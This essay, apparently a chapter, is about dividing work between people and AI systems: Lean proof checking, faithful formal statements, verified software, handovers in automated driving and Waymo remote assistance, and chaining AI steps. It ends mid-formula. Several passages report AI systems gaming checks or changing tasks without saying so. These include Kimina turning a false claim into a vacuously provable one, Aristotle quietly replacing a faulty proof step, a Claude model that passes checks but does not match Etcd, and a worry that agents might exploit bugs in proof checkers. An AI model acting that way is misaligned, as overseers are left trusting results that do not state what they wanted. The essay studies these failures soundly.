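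Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran further checks, which found no errors, and began a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could explain why. On 25 November a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, less than half a percent of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. Parnas wanted a division to survive this sort of change, in which the whole inside of one part is replaced and the statement that people vetted can stay as it was.

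Faults are also easy to trace. If a theorem that passes the check turns out not to be what people wanted, either the statement was wrong or the checker was. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

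Hiding the method is a drawback for people who want the argument as well as the result. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, turned into Lean. The mathematicians noticed only afterwards that a step in the draft was wrong, which puzzled them because the formal proof had already passed. They had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics to find out that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. If they had missed the error, the paper would have printed an incorrect proof of a true theorem.

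### Statements that miss what people meant

Formal statements are easy to get slightly wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the statement looks right and still compiles.

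An expert would spot that at once, because the statement takes up two lines. Others are much longer. For the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, a proposed formal statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its essential definitions take about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. So the person's share of the work can grow a great deal even if they do none of the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement was already in Mathlib.

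A reader may also assume that the code covers more than it does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did so. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

A more worrying error is one that makes a false claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports a case from FaithformBench, a benchmark for systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. One system, Kimina, was given the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 3² × 5 = 45, so a faithful translation would have been impossible to prove. But Kimina declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, an "if" statement is true when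 its condition can never be met, so a prover could now establish the false claim and the kernel would rightly accept it. Every specially trained translator tested made silent changes like this, and those best at translating correct statements made them most.

Sometimes a failed proof reveals an error in the statement. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to write part of the theory of machine learning in Lean, found three false target statements that had survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One used a rectangle to bound the area under a curve from above, which works if the curve only rises or only falls, but this curve did neither. The agent kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing ever more drastic rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples to the statements. The paper calls a successful proof of a false statement the most dangerous failure encountered in the project,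 but the agent never completed these proofs, and with a sound checker it couldn't have. Kimina's kind of error is harder to catch, because a vacuously true statement can be proved without difficulty. *AI4SLT* recommends that a person review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it, which would help with both kinds of error.

Benchmarks for AI provers have contained both kinds of mistake. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) corrects a widely used set of competition problems. In one problem, a missing pair of parentheses made the theorem unprovable. In another, the formal version included three assumptions that contestants in 1990 had to work out themselves.

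Errors like these seem to be common when AI writes the statement as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this problem and so has an interest in stressing it, but the figures come from other people's research.

### Proofs about software

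Anthropic and the company Theorem have used the same division of labor on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved certain security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and in the process found bugs that people had missed for years.

The specification came from existing tests. Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of these tests into formal properties, which require the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under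 64 megabytes. A fuzz test tries only some of those inputs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs.

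Reusing the tests saved people from writing 239 specifications by hand, but it also determined what Claude would prove, which was that the code doesn't crash. This is a weak property. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, unless a test happened to include an assertion about the picture. In one case, Anthropic also had Claude prove something stronger, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published description. This was possible because the description already existed.

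The guarantee also applies only to single-threaded programs running with a fixed amount of memory, in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, a type that most computers don't use. It doesn't prove that the library won't crash when processing a 100-megabyte file or running on a laptop. Software outside the specification can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run.

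Working on compiled code did avoid one common problem. If an AI system writes a simplified model of a program and proves things about the model, the proofs may have little to do with the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned more or less the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying method. It passed the checks but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the software.

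Someone also has to make choices that no prover can make. For a queue that several programs use at once, Tolmach and Klaus list questions such as whether the items must come out in the order they went in, and whether the computer can run out of memory. A proof can start only after someone has answered them. For most work outside mathematics and software there is no kernel, and people have to spend their own time checking.

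### Requests that leave something out

Most requests are far less complete than a theorem in Lean, and so are some mathematical questions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, distinguishes three sources of unfaithful statements. The translation may be wrong, the original may leave out details readers are expected to fill in, or the original may not say what its author intended. A better translator would fix only the wrong translations, because in the other cases someone has to decide what the question is. Several attempts to formalize Paul Erdős's problem 978 showed that it needed extra conditions, and its editors reworded the original.

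Problem 728 shows how an answer can help with that decision. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle on 4 January 2026. The published problem was vague, and the proof settled one reading of it, but it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that reading. Participants in an online forum then agreed on which version was the real problem. The next day Barreto asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to that version, and it could. The AI did its part correctly both times, but the exchange took two rounds because the people had not finished deciding what to ask for.

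Ana's trip has both kinds of gap. If she forgets to mention her partner's trouble with stairs, the system can ask whether anyone in the party has difficulty walking, and she can answer at once. But a general question about her preferences won't reveal her dislike of early departures, because she discovers it only when she sees one on the itinerary.

The number of rounds such wants require has a rough upper limit. Suppose Ana has m requirements that she will recognize only when a draft breaks them, and that the system respects everything she has told it so far. Each draft she rejects then reveals at least one new requirement, so she needs at most m + 1 drafts. If there are three such requirements and the first draft has an even chance of breaking each one, independently of the others, it satisfies all three only one time in eight, so a single exchange is unlikely to be enough. The system can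 speed things up by showing several itineraries at once, or by asking a specific question such as "Would you leave home at four in the morning to save 60 euros?", which works as a small draft. The limit also assumes that Ana's wants don't change, but seeing a hotel with a pool might make her want a pool, which would increase m.

Asking helps only if the system notices that something is missing, and the evidence from formal work is not encouraging. Kimina changed the problem without comment. The agent in *AI4SLT* kept trying to repair its proofs when it should have questioned the statement. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study of Verus, a program-verification tool, in which AI-written specifications left out assumptions about the input or accepted wrong outputs, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. An agent that fills a gap with a plausible guess gives its user no sign of the gap.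 Still, Kimina is a specialized translator with no obvious way to ask questions, and a general agent that can write to its user may do better.

### People as callable tools

Tang and colleagues' system planned trips and outlined stories with a person on call, and its interface includes a way for the AI to ask that person for input. It borrows from the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside software, in which each tool comes with a description of what it does, needs and returns. Here the tool is a person, and the description lists that person's abilities, private information and authority, including what the AI may be told. Participants filled in a questionnaire a day before the experiment, and the AI model received their answers as a profile.

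In trip planning, the system asks the person a question when a preference is unclear, when someone has to choose between cost and comfort, or when several valid options remain. It then uses the answer to update the state of the plan. In Parnas's terms, the form hides the planning from the person and how the person reaches an answer from the system. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that people make awkward tools, because they can be slow, answer differently from one day to the next, refuse, or want to negotiate.

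Both versions of the system used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same travel tools, turn limits and 15-minute sessions. They differed only in whether the system could call on the person, so the better results of the AI-led version are some evidence that structured asking is useful. The results don't measure the value of asking itself, because participants in the conventional version could volunteer whatever they liked in the chat. GPT-4o is also an old model now. And the experimenters supplied the trips, some with preferences attached, so a participant told to plan a trip from Ithaca to Newark had less to discover about their own wants than Ana does about her holiday.

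A fixed form suits some of these calls better than others. "May I spend 1,940 euros?" and "Can everyone in your party climb stairs?" need only a yes or no. The choice between cost and comfort is harder to put in that form. Whether Ana should pay 40 euros more for a later flight depends on what is left for the hotel and what she would do with the extra morning, so she can't answer sensibly from the question alone. The system can attach the rest of the plan, but then she has to read it.

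## Making the state of the work readable at a handover

How quickly Ana or anyone who joins the work partway through can read the rest of the plan depends on how the system has recorded it. Suppose she uses a travel agency where an AI system searches for flights and hotels and Rui, a clerk, books them. This division is clean while the system works, since Rui needs only the chosen options and the budget. One evening the system breaks down mid-search, and Rui has to finish the job. Two seats are on hold until midnight. The system has ruled out four hotels because of their stairs, and Ana hasn't yet answered a question about a fifth. If the only record is a log of 600 searches, Rui will probably look up the four hotels again, and he may lose the seats before he learns about them.

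### What the next worker has to know

Human factors researchers would say that Rui lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, described three levels of it: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and foreseeing what will happen next. Even a complete log gets Rui only to the first level, where he finds the two seats. He reaches the second when he realizes that no other seats fit Ana's budget, and the third when he sees that he will lose these two at midnight unless he pays.

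People who work together also need to know what the others know. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2005), Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods use "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and rely on to coordinate. In a typical breakdown they describe, one person wrongly assumes that another knows something. The other doesn't know there is anything to ask, and the first takes the lack of questions as a sign that all is well. If Rui receives a hotel booking with no mention of stairs, he has no reason to ask about them, and he might switch to a cheaper room on the fourth floor.

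The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why someone who only watches a machine is badly placed to take over from it. Designers of industrial plants automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the process and step in when the automation failed. But people learn the state of a process largely by controlling it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only watched has less of this feel, but needs more of it because automation tends to fail when something unusual is happening. Even motivated people also can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Operators lose skills they seldom use, as the 1951 report had warned about pilots, so Bainbridge thought the most successful automated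 systems might require the most operator training, because operators seldom have to step in.

If people learn the state of the work by doing it, a written record may never fully replace that experience. How much of it a record can replace is partly an empirical question.

### Ten minutes each

In late 2018 the research organization Ought ran an experiment called Relay to explore factored cognition, the idea that people can break hard thinking into small questions, each answerable without knowledge of the whole. It recruited 103 volunteer programmers to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need both some insight and a working program. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. Then a new player, who had seen none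 of the earlier work, took over. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total over 288 turns, an average of 72 minutes per problem. In their 2020 write-up, the organizers estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem.

A relay can stall when each turn leaves more for the next player to read. Suppose a problem needs an hour of work, players take ten-minute turns, and each turn adds a minute of reading for every later player. The first player works for ten minutes, the second reads for one minute and works for nine, and the third reads for two and works for eight. After ten turns they have done 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 minutes of work, and from then on each player spends the whole turn reading, so nobody finishes the problem, however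 many people join. Now suppose the sixth player reads for five minutes and spends the other five tidying the notes, so that the next player can read them in one. The first five players have done 40 minutes of work, the seventh and eighth add nine and eight to make 57, and the ninth finishes the problem.

In the experiment, one player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried. On one problem, about prime numbers in geometric sequences, players spent some of their turns cleaning up the notes and writing down what to do next. Players also began using square brackets and strikethrough in their notes to help later players decide what to skip.

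The same player made the most progress when the notes included a specific next action. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. One organizer also concluded that it helps to decide first what each piece of work should return to whoever asked for it. The person doing the piece then needs to know much less, as Parnas had found with his modules.

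Bugs were harder to deal with, because finding one often requires understanding both the problem and the code. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total. They were counting numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighboring digits always differ by one. Their program kept track of which digits had appeared so far, but one line recorded the first digit as absent. That line stayed in the code through to the last player and probably kept the chain from getting the right answer. Running the program on ten-digit numbers alone could have exposed the bug. Only one of them, 9876543210, meets both conditions, and if the rest of the code was right, the program would have missed it because it recorded the 9 as absent. But a player with ten minutes may have seen little reason to test code that 30 people had already handed on.

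Other chains went better. In three attempts at a problem called Prize Strings, players built quickly on each other's work and reached the correct answer. On another problem, players technically failed, but their answer was off by only 0.00000001.

The organizers concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone on problems like these. They made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and most chains never reached an answer, so nobody knows how long those problems would have taken. A small group of players did much of the work and had to spread their turns over 40 problems, 15 of which never had a chain of more than five people. The players were only beginning to develop strategies, so practice might have helped. What the results mean for the oversight of AI is still in dispute.

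AI agents face a similar constraint when every session starts from scratch, which is why Carlini's compiler agents kept progress files. But a model can read ten pages in seconds, so when a person and an AI system hand work to each other, the person's reading time is usually scarcer. The notes the AI leaves for the person therefore matter most.

### Taking over a moving car

A Relay player who ran out of time could leave the problem unchanged, but a driver taking over a moving car can't. In conditionally automated driving, the car steers and brakes by itself, and the driver may read or watch a film. When the system reaches its limits, for example because the lane markings disappear, it issues a takeover request. The time budget is the number of seconds the driver then has before the car reaches the point the system can't handle.

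*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to intervene after a request or a critical event. A car at 120 kilometers per hour covers about 90 meters in that time. Average times in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows some of the differences from studies that compared two conditions directly.

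| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| a longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| a hands-free visual task, such as watching a fixed screen, instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| the second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |

These figures measure when drivers act, which may be before they understand the road. A handheld device affects takeover time much more than a fixed screen does, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers need longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to notice and process the request. Drivers who had more time took longer to respond, probably to check their mirrors and settle into position, so a slow takeover can be a good one, and some studies found fast takeovers with dangerously hard braking or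 steering. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers were in no real danger, and the averages exclude drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues also point out that accidents depend more on the slowest drivers than on typical ones.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time drivers should get to take over from automation. Researchers have often given distracted drivers a time budget of seven seconds, but in one of the reviewed experiments, drivers given that long still had low situation awareness. In ten studies that recommended a budget, the recommendation exceeded the takeover time of 2.65 seconds by an average of six seconds. Most of the recommended time was therefore for what comes after the driver's first deliberate action, such as steadying the car and completing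 a maneuver. Drivers may need even more time than this. In eight of the ten studies, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so the six-second average partly reflects which budgets they chose to test.

But more time isn't always better. A driver who gets a request long before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The right amount of time also depends on speed. One study found that seven seconds was suitable between 100 and 130 kilometers per hour but too long at 80. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need, from signals such as where the driver is looking, and then add a buffer. The prediction is useful only if the system detects its own limits early enough, so Zhang and colleagues would put more effort into longer-range sensors and driver training than into new kinds of alarm.

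### Answering a question for a driverless car

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, avoids this kind of handover by leaving control with the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car in an ambiguous situation can send a question to a remote worker, who replies with information or advice. The car's software can use or reject the reply, and the worker does not monitor the car before or after the exchange. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. Even with no idle time, they would have had less than two minutes per ride on average.

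A letter from Waymo, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), adds that replies take seconds on average, and that the software usually resolves its question before the reply arrives. The questions range from whether the car is clean to how it might get around an obstacle, and the car can often stand still while it waits. A worker answering a question has far less to take in than a driver taking the wheel, because the question shows which part of the state is relevant.

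Even a narrow question can get a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan replied "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past, as did five vehicles with human drivers, and there was no crash.

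The worker gave a false answer to a clear question, but the fault may not be the worker's alone. The car had stopped correctly before the software asked, and Waymo maintains that the software can reject bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office, cites the incident as a reason to doubt that companies' cars do reject it. The investigators had not determined a cause by March 2026. Much depends on what the worker could see, since a remote worker learns only as much about the car's situation as the pictures sent with the question show. All seven companies that the senator's office questioned, including Waymo, refused to say how often their remote workers intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on them.

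A small pool of workers can serve a large fleet only if the cars' requests arrive at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a worker before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the resulting delays added to congestion in some places.

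According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities commission, some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and some cars were left standing at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these were at dark signals, and some had ordinary causes such as traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

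San Francisco told the commission about more serious effects: three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, and long waits for emergency dispatchers. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologized at a later hearing for the disruption and explained that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

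A backlog of this kind can build up quickly. Suppose ten workers can each answer three questions a minute. If 25 questions arrive every minute, cars hardly wait. If 36 arrive, the backlog grows by six a minute, so after half an hour 180 cars are waiting and a new question takes six minutes to reach a worker. Hiring more workers would raise the limit, but in San Francisco many of the questions had the same cause, and confirming that one signal was dark did not help the car at the next intersection. Waymo has since introduced a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives all the cars there the missing context and reduces their requests. It also set up an alert for sudden rises in questions about dead signals.

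### When each side controls part of the system

In both kinds of driving, only one party controls the car at a time. In technical support, control is often split between the two parties, as is knowledge. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests an AI agent that helps a customer whose phone isn't working properly. The agent can look up the customer's account and change it, for instance by enabling roaming. Only the customer, played by a second AI model, can read the phone's screen or turn off airplane mode. Each has to learn about the other's half through conversation. The test has 114 phone problems, each combining two to nine faults. The agent succeeds if the phone works at the end, regardless of what the two wrote.

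To measure how shared control affects success, Barres and colleagues also ran the test with no customer and gave the agent both sets of controls. Sharing control with a customer lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to 34% of tasks, and by 25 points for its o4-mini. The agents did better when they received the correct sequence of actions in advance and only had to carry it out with the customer, so some of their failures came from reasoning rather than communication.

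Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the harm from sharing control. The agent working alone received a ticket that summarized the problem and stated what would count as a solution. It therefore started with a clearer account of the state of the work as well as more control, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The simulated customer also made mistakes. People who checked 50 conversations found three in which such a mistake made the task impossible, which can't happen when there is no customer.

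The scores are also out of date. In August 2025, two months after the paper appeared, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved about 97% of these phone problems, so sharing control with this customer can account for little loss. The customer's half of the state was hidden but easy to describe. An agent that asks whether airplane mode is on gets a short and usually true answer, so a better agent can make the state readable by asking good questions. Work across this boundary improved a great deal as models became more capable, unlike in hand-and-brain chess, where players aren't allowed to ask the question that would help.

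Real customers may be harder to question than simulated ones. The 2025 agents did worse with simulated customers who had little technical knowledge than with those who knew their phones fairly well. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't fully represent the gap between experts and novices, in which an expert has to work out how a novice thinks the system works. For example, a customer who believes that airplane mode only matters on airplanes may answer a different question from the one the agent asked.

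The benchmark also covers airline and retail support, where the agent controls everything and the customer only talks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that an agent passes these tasks only if the final database is correct and the customer has received all essential information. An agent that correctly changes a customer's flight but doesn't mention the new departure time therefore fails. This rule is sensible because the customer needs to know when to be at the airport.

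### What to hand over

Half a page of notes would have been enough for Rui. It would start with the current state of the trip, including the two seats, their price, the midnight deadline and the money left for a hotel. It would then list what the system had tried and why each attempt failed. Knowing that a hotel was unsuitable because of its stairs, Rui could reconsider it if it has since installed an elevator. The notes would name the next action, such as phoning the fifth hotel about its entrance. They would also record who is responsible for what: Ana has a question to answer, only she can approve spending more than 2,000 euros, and nobody else at the agency is working on her trip.

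Different kinds of work need these entries in different proportions. A driver taking over a car needs to know its current condition and what to do next, and has no time for a history. A Relay player needed to know which approaches had failed, in a few lines rather than ten pages. For the support agent, the most useful entry is who holds which information, because it shows which facts only the customer can supply.

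Someone also has to keep the notes up to date. A system that has broken down can't write a summary, so it has to save one as it works. Entries can be wrong, as the 41 players discovered too late or not at all, so a note that some code works is much more useful if it includes the test the code passed. Entries also expire. A note that two seats are on hold will mislead Rui at five past midnight unless it gives the deadline. If the work can wait, the two workers can also overlap, like the operators who came in half an hour early, so that the newcomer can ask about anything the notes leave out.

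## Checking costs and the order of the steps

Good notes show Rui where the work stands, but a person still has to spend time checking whether it is correct. If Ana had to approve every fare the system compared, she might as well search for flights herself. She can save time by letting the system do several steps in a row and checking only the final result. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) work out when a firm should do this. It depends on the order of the steps as well as on whether a person or the AI is better at each one.

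### One check for several steps

In one model, a job is a fixed sequence of steps, and the firm wants to complete them all with as little human time as possible. A person can do a step by hand, which takes time tᴹ, or have the AI attempt it and check the result. Instructing the AI and checking one attempt takes time tᴬ, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. The person repeats this until an attempt succeeds, which takes 1/q attempts on average, for an average total time of tᴬ/q.

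The AI can also do a run of consecutive steps while a person checks only the last output. This is an AI chain, and nobody sees the results of the earlier steps. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success, Q, is the product of the individual chances. After a failure the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected cost is therefore

tᴬ of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) = tᴬ / Q

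One of the paper's examples has three abstract steps. They could be part of Ana's trip, with the times in minutes.

| Step | By hand (tᴹ) | Checking one attempt (tᴬ) | AI's chance of success (q) | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finding flights | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | by hand, 25 |
| finding out whether a hotel has stairs | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | by hand, 6 |
| drafting the itinerary | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | AI, 4/0.9 = 4.4 |

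If Ana and the system each do the steps they are better at, she finds the flights and phones the hotel, the system drafts the itinerary, and she spends 35.4 minutes. If the system does all three steps as one chain, Q is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2565, and she spends 4/0.2565 = 15.6 minutes. She reads about four drafts on average, but never checks the flight search separately.

The arrangement that takes the least time therefore gives the AI the hotel question, even though it fails at that step seven times out of ten. Checking the flight search separately takes as long as doing it, so the AI can save Ana those 25 minutes only if it continues straight into the hotel question. Fitts's list would produce the wrong division of labor here even with perfect information about who is better at each step.

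Peyman Shahidi, a co-author of the paper, puts more weight on the danger of hard steps, warning in an interview with Burnham (*How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*) that a single very hard step will "undermine the entire operation". With the numbers above, a step would have to be very hard to do that, since Ana would do better to take back the flights and the hotel only if the system's chance of answering the hotel question fell below about 12%.

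Demirer and colleagues make some generous assumptions in their model, including that the AI's own time costs nothing, that its failures are independent of each other, and that a check takes equally long however many steps came before it. They point out that checks could take longer for longer chains without changing the basic argument, as long as each added step lengthens the check by less than the time the step would take separately. They also assume that looking at the last output reveals every mistake, including those in steps nobody saw.

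### The same steps in a different order

In another example, the order of the steps determines whether using AI saves time. The job has two steps that are fairly easy for AI (8 minutes by hand, 6 to check, q = 0.7) and two that are hard (6 by hand, 3.5 to check, q = 0.3). Giving the AI any single step would take longer than doing it by hand, at 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes for an easy step and 3.5/0.3 = 11.7 for a hard one. If easy and hard steps alternate, chains don't help either, and a person does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps come first, the AI can chain them, which takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16 and reduces the total to about 24.2.

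Demirer and colleagues derive a fragmentation index to compare workflows without finding the best arrangement of each. If all checks take the same time, and no step is quicker by hand than one check, the order of the steps affects the index only through the sum of the products of neighboring success rates. A higher sum means a lower index. For the four steps above, the sum is 0.63 when easy and hard steps alternate and 0.79 when the easy ones come first. The index is only a rough guide to cost, because the paper proves only that it lies between 25% and 125% of the lowest possible cost.

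Burnham's article compares lecturing with tutoring, which both involve explaining material. A lecturer prepares much of it in advance, so AI can do several preparation steps in a row. A tutor goes back and forth with a student, and each reply interrupts the sequence of AI steps.

A tutor can't do much about this, but Ana may be able to change the order of her steps. Suppose she picks a hotel and phones it before the system starts. The system can then chain the flights and the itinerary, with a success rate of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Her total is 6 + 4/0.855 = 10.7 minutes, compared with 15.6 minutes for the full chain, and the system no longer has to answer the question it usually gets wrong. But, as with a fixed hotel budget, she may miss a better combination.

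The paper treats boundaries between human workers in a similar way. It assumes that a worker's wage covers every skill the job requires, so splitting a job avoids paying an expert's wage for simple work. But each split adds a hand-off, which is cheap after a self-contained result, such as a signed-off specification, and expensive partway through a piece of work. AI can reduce both the skill a job requires and the cost of handing work over, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

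### Signs of chains in real work

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two datasets. The first covers 872 US occupations from O*NET, a government database of the tasks in each occupation. They combined it with human ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up ("exposed" tasks) and with Anthropic's data on which tasks people do with Claude. The second covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners listed in order.

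| Prediction | Occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| steps done by AI come in blocks | average block of 1.45 steps, longer than in random reshuffles | average block of 1.16 steps, also longer |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the one before or after | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely, after allowing for the type of occupation or work | too few suitable cases to test |
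| AI does less if the exposed steps are scattered | no clear effect | a clear effect in all three versions of the analysis |

The evidence supports the first two predictions, although the blocks are short. The evidence on scattered steps is weaker. Demirer and colleagues reported in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper that scattering lowers AI use at the job level, but in the October version they detect this only in business processes. They suggest the effect is easier to find there because practitioners recorded the real order of the steps.

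O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, order them. Changing the prompt in ten ways did not alter the results, and the method largely reproduced the order of processes whose order was already known. These checks are reassuring, but a language model may still tend to put similar tasks next to each other. Because similar tasks often suit AI equally well, this could produce blocks of AI tasks even if nobody had chained tasks together.

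For the business processes, the problem is that each step's ratings and usage data come from the O*NET task with the most similar wording, so neighboring steps with similar descriptions may have received the same label from the same task. Neither dataset records whether a person checked the work between two steps. The results therefore show that AI use clusters, but they don't show that people skip the checks between steps, and the model's savings come from skipping them.

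### Attention as the link between tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches some similar conclusions without relying on the order of the steps. Its model builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together, so one task done badly spoils the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates this with a drummer who is only mostly on the beat.

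In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, and automating one task leaves more of it for the others. Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks, and the quality of each is the hours spent on it divided by six. If the worker spends two hours on each, the product of the three qualities is (1/3)³, or about 0.037. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.3, slightly below the worker's 1/3, the worker can spend three hours on each of the other two. The product then roughly doubles, to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075.

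Both papers therefore find that automating a task can be worthwhile even if the machine does it worse than the person, and that several tasks may be worth automating only together. Demirer and colleagues count the time saved as lower cost, while in Gans and Goldfarb's model the worker spends it on the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a worker's income can rise under partial automation, and that adding up the automation risk of each task overstates how much work people will lose. If checking is one of the remaining tasks, Ana could spend some of the time she saves with a chain on checking more carefully.

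### When the check misses mistakes

She may need them, because real checks miss things. The following calculations are not from Demirer and colleagues, but add an imperfect check to their example. Suppose a check catches a share c of bad results and never rejects a good one. Out of all attempts, a share Q is good and Ana accepts it, and a share (1 − Q)(1 − c) is bad and she accepts it anyway. The share of accepted results that are wrong is then

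(1 − Q)(1 − c) / (Q + (1 − Q)(1 − c))

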